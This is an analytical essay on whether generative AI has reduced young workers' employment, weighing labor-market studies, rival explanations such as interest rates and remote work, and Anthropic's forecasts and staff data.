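Exposure ratings can't show whether an employer has adopted AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, therefore combines the theoretical ratings with a measure of adoption. The measure is based on how often job advertisements ask for AI or machine-learning skills. The paper classifies CPS respondents by the exposure of their occupation and the adoption rate of their industry. About a quarter of the labor force is above average on both, including software developers at computer services firms, lawyers and accountants.

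Since ChatGPT's release, the share of unemployed people who find work in a month has fallen more in this group than in others, while rates of job loss have changed by similar amounts. The share has fallen less for exposed workers in industries with low adoption, such as hospital nurses and construction managers. This difference is useful evidence for an AI effect, because exposure alone would not predict it.

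Unemployment in the high-exposure, high-adoption group rose by slightly less than 1 percentage point between the end of 2022 and May 2026, compared with 0.4 points among workers low on both measures. The difference of about half a point is too small for the Anthropic unemployment test to detect, so the two results are compatible.

Ahn and Carollo also found a larger drop in job switching among the most exposed workers. Some of the decline in job starts that Massenkoff and McCrory found may therefore reflect employed people switching jobs less often. The adoption measure is imperfect, because industries that advertise for AI skills are often the ones that expanded fastest during the pandemic, and a company can ask for such skills without using AI to replace anyone. Job finding in the group with high exposure and adoption also recovered somewhat in early 2026, while the Stanford gap was still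 widening.

### How much depends on education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a difference of about 18 percentage points in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in a sample of companies they can follow back to 2018. When they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference falls to about 9 points and is only weakly significant. In a comparison sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the difference from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer significant.

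Which figure is better depends on why education matters. Generative AI is good at the formal, written knowledge that colleges teach, so an occupation's share of graduates may partly measure how much of its work AI can do. Controlling for education would then remove some of the effect of AI. But if employers became less interested in graduates for another reason, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, the smaller estimate would be more accurate.

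The data can't easily separate the effect of AI from that of weaker demand for graduates, because the occupations more exposed to AI also tend to employ more graduates. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. A problem confined to graduates probably doesn't explain the whole hiring gap, since the gap also appears among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Fairlie and Wu also found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, which is evidence against a general collapse in demand for graduates.

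### Smaller effects in national surveys

ADP's sample overrepresents large companies and exposed jobs, and it leaves out companies founded after 2021. If start-ups are hiring the junior analysts whom large companies no longer want, ADP's records would show a loss of jobs that did not occur in the US economy as a whole.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. In the survey, young workers' employment grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, and the difference was not significant. The gap in ADP's payroll records over the same period was 13 points. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The sources differ most in education, health and public administration. Part of that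 difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 responses.

The CPS has more recent data. Meng and Chen compare workers aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49, inside and outside the most exposed fifth of occupations. They measure changes in logarithms, which are close to percentages when the changes are small. The table shows changes between January–October 2022 and July 2025–September 2026.

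| | Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25 | +0.002 | +0.079 | −0.077 |
| Ages 30–49 | +0.086 | +0.036 | +0.050 |

The difference between the age groups is −0.077 − 0.050 = −0.127, or about 12%. Young people's employment stayed flat in exposed jobs while it grew in other jobs, and older workers' employment grew faster in exposed jobs than in others. With Anthropic's observed exposure in place of the theoretical ratings, the difference is −0.076 and not statistically significant.

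When Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, the contrast shrank from −0.127 to −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a hypothetical example, if California had 10,000 young software developers and lost 2,000 of them, while 19 small occupations with 100 young workers each stayed the same, total employment would fall by 17% but the average decline across the 20 occupations would be only 1%.

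The two numbers measure different things. A national total is the better guide to how many young people have exposed jobs, but the survey does not show a decline spread across most exposed occupations. The equal-weight method uses only combinations in which the survey found someone employed, so it can miss places where young workers have disappeared. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators are less sensitive to the choice of weighting, with a national contrast of −0.156 in total and −0.162 with equal weights. However, they classify workers by industry, so they can't show whether young people lost the exposed jobs within an industry or other jobs there.

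### Exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

AI can't explain a decline that began before employers had much access to it. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance claims to estimate each month's risk of receiving unemployment benefits in 22 broad occupational groups. In the more exposed groups, the risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November. It then leveled off instead of accelerating. GitHub's Copilot, an AI tool that completes computer code, came out in June 2022, but it could hardly have affected office clerks or lawyers.

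Because insurance claims can miss recent graduates, Frank and colleagues also analyzed more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were underrepresented among people starting the most exposed jobs, compared with the classes of 2013 to 2020 at the same point after graduation. The shortfall began before ChatGPT's release and changed little when ChatGPT came out. These classes also fell behind in well-paid jobs generally, so the problem was not limited to jobs exposed to AI.

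The payroll data also show an early fall, but most of the decline came after that fall had reversed the pandemic boom. In the sample that starts in 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, and by November 2022 the exposed jobs were roughly back to their relative position in 2018 and 2019. The other 17 points came afterward. These data are better evidence about the baseline than the Anthropic hiring estimate, because that estimate compares later years only with 2022.

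### Is the age pattern a sign of AI?

AI could explain why junior workers lose ground while experienced workers in the same occupations do not, since a language model can do many of the simple tasks that employers give to beginners. But an ordinary hiring slowdown could also explain it, because slowdowns hurt young people most. Suppose a company has 100 junior and 100 senior employees, and each year it hires 40 juniors and 10 seniors to replace those who leave. If it cuts hiring by a quarter at both levels, it will have 90 juniors and 97.5 seniors a year later, a loss four times as large among juniors.

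Exposed occupations are especially sensitive to this because they often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but answer that a similar gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and other jobs differ less in how much young people depend on new hiring.

Data on job advertisements cast some doubt on the idea that AI reduces hiring specifically for beginners. According to Frank and colleagues, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that vacancies for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates. Ahn and Carollo report a fall in job finding that covers workers of all ages, and they find that people aged 25 to 54 make up a growing share of the unemployed in the most exposed groups. Even if hiring has weakened for experienced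 workers too, their employment could hold up because most of them already have jobs and employers are not dismissing them at higher rates.

Another reason for caution is that young workers in exposed industries lost ground on a similar scale after two earlier recessions, long before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen applied today's exposure scores to those downturns in the 21 states with data for all three periods. The contrast between young and older workers was −0.168 after the 2001 recession and −0.193 after the 2008–2009 recession, compared with −0.178 recently.

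But the recent period differs from both earlier episodes in two ways. Older workers' employment in exposed industries fell in those episodes, but this time it has held steady or risen slightly. The earlier declines also accompanied recessions. In 30 windows between 2004 and 2019 that excluded the 2007–2009 recession, nearly all the contrasts lay between −0.084 and +0.083, so a contrast of −0.178 is unusual for a growing economy.

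The contrast is less unusual within sectors. When Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, they got a contrast at least as large about 12% of the time. Something that affected whole sectors, such as finance or information, could therefore have produced much of the pattern.

### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, around when unemployment risk started to rise in exposed occupations. In Frank and colleagues' analysis, the narrowing gap in unemployment risk between exposed and other occupations follows the federal funds rate, the central bank's main policy rate. Once they account for this relationship, the apparently large additional effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release is no longer significant.

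Interest rates stayed high for most of the period in which companies were adopting AI, so a regression has limited power to separate the two effects. In a different test, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data and adjusted their comparison for estimates of how strongly each occupation had responded to interest rates before 2020. The gap for the youngest workers stayed at 18 points. AI-exposed occupations are generally less sensitive to interest rates than others, because the most sensitive jobs are in fields such as construction. But the estimates come from a period when rates mainly affected the production of goods, so they may understate how the 2022 increases affected technology and consulting firms.

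The end of the pandemic hiring boom is another possible explanation, and it overlapped with the spread of AI. Job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. That year, a US tax change also made developers more expensive to employ by requiring companies to spread deductions for software development over five years instead of taking them at once. Both could have reduced entry-level hiring even without AI. But leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the payroll result, and leaving out technology companies makes it only slightly smaller. Customer service also contributed to the decline.

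Neither explanation fits later events well. A correction should stop once employment returns to normal, and pressure from interest rates should ease as they fall. The Stanford gap passed its pre-pandemic level in late 2022 and kept widening after rates stabilized and began to fall. Meng and Chen find an even later change in the CPS, where the contrast averaged only −0.018 from November 2022 to June 2025 and −0.127 after that. The survey is too small to rule out a sizable decline in the earlier period, but a drop that became visible only in mid-2025 is hard to attribute to overhiring four years earlier.

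### Remote work

Remote work is the strongest rival explanation because it gives employers a reason to avoid beginners in particular. Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that new staff learn by watching colleagues and being corrected often, and that this training takes more of a senior employee's time when everyone is at home. One study they cite found that engineers who sit near their coworkers receive 18% more feedback on their code, and that younger engineers benefit most.

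This effect is hard to separate from AI's because occupations exposed to AI also tend to be suitable for remote work. The rank correlation between the two is 0.77, with software developers near the top of both lists and electricians near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler analyzed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work were each associated with a drop of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they put both in the same model, the remote-work effect remained and most of the AI effect disappeared.

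A model with two closely related measures can attribute an effect to whichever one is measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and concluded that only implausibly large errors in the AI scores could produce their result. They also found that, among otherwise similar firms, those that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired relatively fewer junior workers from 2023 to 2025. This is better evidence than an occupation's suitability for remote work because it reflects what employers did, though those firms may also have adopted AI sooner.

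The payroll study reaches the opposite conclusion. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues add the remote-work scores that Lambert and Schindler supplied, the gap shrinks only from 18 points to 15. They also find slower growth in exposed jobs that people mostly can't do from home, including bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. Even when they copy the other study's method as closely as they can, AI exposure still predicts a lower junior share of hires. *The Broken Ladder* uses online profiles and job advertisements rather than payrolls, and the two studies define "junior" differently. The comparable estimate in *The Broken Ladder* classifies workers by the seniority of the role, while the payroll study uses age, so a 24-year-old hired directly into a mid-level post is junior only in the payroll study. Nobody has yet applied both definitions to the same workers.

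AI and remote work may also reinforce each other. Forked Lightning's newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* accepts that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, and argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate, routine tasks that computers could process. A manager who already sends written assignments to a junior analyst at home can send the same assignments to a language model. If AI entered many workplaces this way, dividing the decline into an AI share and a remote-work share would be partly arbitrary.

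### Employers that adopted AI

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, come closest to testing the AI explanation directly. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces about AI chatbots, and linked the answers to government records of jobs and pay. In Denmark, too, early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing.

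The fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots. The estimates rule out a difference of more than about a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of employment. About 43% of workplaces encouraged use, so even the largest effect compatible with the data would have lowered the overall share by

0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points.

The share actually fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from around 8%. By this calculation, adoption by employers explains less than a quarter of the decline. The result also held at workplaces that had bought their own chatbots and trained staff to use them.

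The comparison may miss some effects of AI. Around 40% of workers at workplaces with no chatbot policy had used one on the job anyway, which weakens the contrast. A company could also stop hiring because a competitor with AI has taken its customers, or because it expects AI to do the work later, which Humlum and Vestergaard themselves mention as a possible cause. Frank and colleagues cite some evidence against that last explanation, from an experiment in which employers who learned how much white-collar work AI could automate did not change their hiring plans. The main limitation is that the Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents were common and before most of the decline in the CPS.

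Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) reached a different result in the US. They compared companies that advertised for people to introduce generative AI with companies that did not, and found that junior employment fell at the adopters from 2023, mainly because they hired less. Frank and colleagues object that junior employment in the same data had already begun to lag senior employment by mid-2022. The US and Danish results could both be right, because a company that hires specialists to build AI into its operations has gone much further than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot.

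### Which explanation fits which observation

The table rates how well each explanation fits the main findings if it were the only cause.

| Observation | AI | Interest rates | End of the hiring boom | Remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs weakened from early 2022 | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| The payroll gap was still widening in 2026 | Good | Poor | Poor | Partial |
| Young workers lost ground and older ones did not | Good | Partial | Partial | Good |
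| Losses are largest where people use Claude to automate tasks | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots cut no more young jobs than others | Poor | Good | Good | Good |

Remote work could explain only part of the widening gap because it spread in 2020 and 2021. Employers may have needed several years to notice that remote beginners learn slowly, but that would not explain why the gap kept growing for so long. Interest rates and the hiring boom could partly explain the age pattern because any cut in recruitment affects beginners first.

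A mixture of causes best explains the weaker hiring of young workers. The end of the boom and higher interest rates can account for the weakness in 2022, and remote work may have made employers more reluctant to train beginners. AI is the most plausible reason the gap kept growing in 2025 and 2026, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Controlling for education, interest rates and remote work, the Stanford estimate is a loss of 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19-point loss to a 3-point gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused.

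### The employer data that would separate them

AI exposure, remote work and college degrees occur together in the same jobs, so more data on occupations won't resolve the dispute. Researchers need to compare employers that hire for the same occupation but differ in their use of AI, share of remote work and dependence on borrowing. ADP's records don't currently allow this comparison because the company removes employers' identities, so researchers can't add information about AI use.

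If AI is causing the weaker hiring of young workers, companies that automate a task should hire fewer beginners to do it, whether staff work at home or in the office. If remote work is the cause, junior hiring should recover at companies that bring people back to the office, even if they use AI heavily. Higher interest rates should reduce hiring mainly at companies that rely on borrowed money or new investment, and should affect experienced staff as well as beginners.

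Meng and Chen list the records that would reveal what employers decided. Vacancies and accepted offers would show whether a company had stopped recruiting, and its response to each resignation would show whether it was leaving junior posts unfilled. Reasons for departure would separate dismissals from resignations. Researchers would have to measure AI use before these decisions, because a company may turn to AI when it can't find junior staff. Even then, companies that choose to adopt AI may already be growing faster or cutting costs. A company that introduced the same AI tool in some offices months before others, for reasons unrelated to staffing, would provide a much better comparison.

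## Whether the absence of job losses so far says anything about the coming years

Two senior people at Anthropic have made very different forecasts from much the same evidence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has warned that AI could cause severe job losses within a few years. Peter McCrory, the head of economics and co-author of the March study, expects no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI before mid-2027. The lack of job losses so far does little to favor one forecast over the other, because they mostly cover different years.

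### Amodei's warning

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Lichtenberg traces how his position has since changed. In a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace people from the lower skill levels upward and might create a lasting underclass. By May he was more hopeful, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he again warned that large and enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and he called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

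The most serious part of Amodei's case is the idea that AI is a general substitute for human workers. People who lost work to earlier machines could usually move to jobs that needed other skills. If AI can learn most kinds of mental work, workers will face competition from it in those jobs too. Amodei also says that AI is advancing faster than any earlier general-purpose technology, which would leave workers less time to retrain.

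### McCrory's forecast

McCrory made the opposite case in a July 2026 essay, "Why hasn't AI increased unemployment?". He wrote that AI so far looks like a "skill-biased, labor-augmenting technology", meaning that it mainly makes skilled workers more productive, according to The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn't Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026). By his figures, quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, or over 400-fold in two years, and a fifth of US firms were using AI. Unemployment was nevertheless 4.2% in June, and claims for unemployment benefits had stayed low for four years.

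Other data are also evidence against large-scale replacement of workers by AI. US labor productivity grew by 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, compared with 1.6% before the pandemic, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026). If companies were replacing workers on that scale, output per remaining worker should have grown much faster. Job postings for software engineers have also risen more than the average for other jobs since May 2025, according to a Chinese account of the essay, 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026).

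McCrory's explanation is that no occupation in O*NET has all of its tasks done by Claude. Every job includes something AI handles badly, such as coordinating people, meeting them in person or working with physical objects. He also points out that experienced users get better results from Claude, which should not happen if it could do the work alone. (People who got poor results may simply have stopped using it, which would make the remaining users look more skilled.)

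"I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote, "at least not because of AI." That qualification makes the forecast difficult to test with the overall unemployment rate, since a rise caused by an ordinary recession would not prove him wrong. The study's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers is a better test, though it can detect only a rise of about 1 percentage point or more.

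### How both forecasts could be right

Amodei's one-to-five-year period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, while McCrory's forecast ends in July 2027. The invented figures below show how both could be right about unemployment. In this example, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to unemployment in the most exposed group in January 2026, and the effect doubles every six months. The group makes up a quarter of workers, so the effect on the national rate is a quarter as large.

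| Date | Added to unemployment in the most exposed group | Added to the national rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| July 2026 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| July 2027 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| July 2028 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| July 2029 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| January 2030 | 25.6 | 6.4 |

If AI's effect on unemployment kept doubling, it would raise the national unemployment rate by only 0.15 points from July 2026 to July 2027, as McCrory expects. By January 2030, it would have raised the rate from 4% to more than 10%. The March study would have found no effect whether the doubling continued or stopped at 0.1 points. Nobody has evidence that unemployment is following this path. The example only shows that a small effect today is compatible with a large one in four years.

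The lack of job losses still counts slightly against Amodei. Suppose that in May 2025 someone thought there was a 50% chance of unemployment reaching 10%, and that if it did, it was equally likely to do so at any time between May 2026 and May 2030. By November 2026, one-eighth of that period had passed without a crisis. The probability would then be

(0.5 × 7/8) ÷ (0.5 × 7/8 + 0.5) = 47%.

The estimated chance of a crisis should probably fall a little further, because a crisis would show early signs. If the most exposed group accounted for the whole increase in unemployment to 10%, that group's unemployment rate would have to rise from 3% to 27%, and the test would detect the change long before it reached that level. But a crisis could still begin in 2028.

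### How fast AI improves and spreads

Amodei expects AI capabilities to improve so quickly that workers and employers can't adjust. McCrory agrees that capabilities are improving fast but calls them "stubbornly jagged", meaning that a model may do one task brilliantly and fail at another that seems no harder.

The March study's unemployment result gives no information about the speed of progress. The study's relevant finding is the gap between theoretical capability and observed exposure, which shows that use had plenty of room to grow in late 2025. A single measurement can't show how fast use is growing, but repeating the calculation with the same rules would. The simpler coverage measure from the Economic Index stayed at about 49% of jobs through February 2026, which supports McCrory's view, although AI agents have spread a lot since.

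People who work with AI expect rapid change. Anthropic's employees think AI will be able to do 75% of their work in four years, while US workers overall expect 28%, according to 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026). The employees may know more about what is coming, or they may have joined the company because they already expected rapid change. More than a third of the Claude users in Anthropic's June survey expected AI to be able to do most of their work within 12 months, but a markedly smaller share expected to lose their jobs, 新智元 reports. Those answers suggest that someone can share Amodei's view of the technology and still accept McCrory's view of employment.

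### Whether the remaining human tasks keep their value

McCrory's observation that there is no occupation in which Claude does every task is weaker evidence against future job losses than it sounds. A task can score zero in the study's data even if Claude could do it well. An employer can also need fewer people when AI does only part of a job. If AI took over three-quarters of the work of an eight-person team, two people could do the rest.

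Whether the other six keep their jobs depends on how much more the company can sell. Amodei's hopeful argument in May relied on sales growing. If AI does 90% of a job, one person can produce what ten did before, so employment holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy three times as much, the company needs 30% of its former staff. Lichtenberg adds that markets need time to expand, and they may not have enough if AI is moving as fast as Amodei claims.

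Programming offers some early evidence. McCrory cites data showing that coding agents increased lines of code 10- to 20-fold but software releases by only 30%, while use of the resulting applications did not grow. He takes this as a sign that testing, design and decisions about what to build still depend on people. The data also count against the expectation that higher demand will protect jobs, because people did not use more software when it became cheaper to write. Job postings for software engineers have rebounded, which is more encouraging.

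McCrory also argues that human expertise remains valuable when agents do the work. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, succeeded more often the more they knew about the subject, but the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing errors fell by nearly half, and the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25%. People with some expertise do better than people with none, but the data are weaker evidence that employers will always need top experts.

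According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, McCrory said in January that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, and that this makes human oversight more valuable. This part of his argument may be the first to stop being true, since AI companies are trying hardest to improve performance on complex tasks.

Observed exposure could help settle this dispute, since the scores will rise if people stop directing Claude and start handing it complete tasks. But the March study did not examine what employers pay for the tasks that remain, so it can't show whether those tasks are gaining or losing value. Its pay comparison uses 2022 data and describes who worked in exposed jobs before ChatGPT's release.

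### If AI automates research

The largest difference between the two forecasts may come from AI that improves AI. McCrory accepts that this could overturn his analysis. He cites a 2017 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which fully automated innovation can produce infinite growth in a finite time. According to the same paper, this might not happen, because if an essential step is hard to automate, it limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become.

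For example, suppose a research project takes ten months and AI makes nine months of the work 100 times faster. The project then takes

9 ÷ 100 + 1 = 1.09 months.

Making the automated part 100 times faster speeds up the whole job only about 9 times. Making that part a million times faster would barely help more, because the rest would still take a month. But if AI learned to do the rest as well, that limit would disappear, and past experience would be a poor guide to what came next.

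According to 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's staff study, agents in the company's research department worked 19 hours for every hour worked by an employee in August 2026. Across the company, however, about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person to respond. Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The waiting time therefore doesn't show how much faster research would go without people.

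The March study measures how people use Claude in existing occupations, so its results don't show how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. If AI did speed up that development, even a precise estimate of AI's effect on employment in 2025 would be little help in predicting its effect in 2029.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In their October 2026 study of employment at Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues, including McCrory and Massenkoff, used employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys and 17 interviews. They suggest that the company's heavy use of AI could make it "a leading indicator" of what will happen to other employers.

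Junior employees fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Their share hardly changed outside the technical departments. The decline was deliberate. According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), core teams began discussing lower demand for junior technical staff in January 2026, and engineering and research teams had given junior hiring less priority by April. In a company survey that month, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams reported that AI had led them to hire fewer people. This is more direct evidence of cause than anything in the national data, from which researchers have to infer employers' reasons.

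These figures are shares, and Anthropic tripled in size in a year. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of its staff over the period. If the company had grown from 100 employees to 300, its junior technical staff would have grown from about 13 (100 × 0.61 × 0.21) to about 24 (300 × 0.56 × 0.14). Their number therefore probably grew by around 80%, even as their share of technical staff fell by a third. The calculation is rough because the dates don't match exactly. Juniors' share of new technical hires dropped to a third of its earlier level, so the number of juniors hired fell only if technical hiring less than tripled.

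### Why Anthropic is a weak guide to other employers

Anthropic's continued hiring is no reassurance for workers elsewhere, because its sales have grown so fast that it can make each employee more productive and still need many more of them. By the study's comparison, its revenue per employee is two to four times what Google and Meta had at the same age. If AI raised productivity by 20% at an insurer whose sales grow by 2% a year, the insurer would need about 15% fewer people (1.02 ÷ 1.20 = 0.85).

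Rapid growth also makes the mix of staff change unusually fast. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). A few months of different hiring can greatly change the workforce of a company like that, whereas the same change would take many years at an employer with long-serving staff. Sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in a year, and research now accounts for only 12%, according to Epoch AI's *Go-to-market is the top hiring category at OpenAI and Anthropic*.

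Anthropic can also hire experienced people whom other companies have trained. Its co-founder Jack Clark says it does so more than before because "the returns on intuition are much greater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Clark expects the same trend to hit the wider economy hard. But employers can't all do this for long, because somebody has to train the next generation of experienced workers. Competition for experienced workers would also raise their pay, making beginners a better bargain.

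Anthropic also has an interest in the results, because it sells AI agents and benefits if investors believe they can do the work of junior engineers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing because it came out shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic did not release the underlying data, so outsiders can't check the figures. Still, the study includes unflattering conclusions. Anthropic lists measures to protect current staff, such as moving them to new roles, but concedes that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

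Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond Anthropic. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are more typical employers than Anthropic, but they are all its customers, and interviews can't measure the drop in hiring across the economy.

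### The latest unemployment rate and McCrory's indicators

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell for "the wrong reason", because about 178,000 people left the labor force. Over the past year the labor force has shrunk by 1 million. If all of them had stayed and been unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%. That is an upper limit for this group, since many must have retired or left the country, and it is still far below 10%.

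Weak job growth is also less alarming than it once was. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that, with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is by most estimates enough to keep unemployment from rising (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026).

McCrory's forecast has so far held, but the national rate is not what he would watch. 新智元 reports two indicators that would count against his view:

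- unemployment in highly exposed jobs starts to diverge from unemployment in other jobs
- human expertise starts to make less difference to the results when people work with AI agents

A widening unemployment gap would be fairly direct evidence of displacement, but it would probably appear late, after hiring had already weakened.

The value of expertise could change before job losses appear, and Anthropic can track it by comparing how often experts and beginners succeed with Claude Code. The comparison would be harder to interpret than job losses, because if beginners did as well as experts, companies might dismiss experts or hire more beginners at lower pay. Anthropic would need employers' hiring and wage records to tell which was happening.
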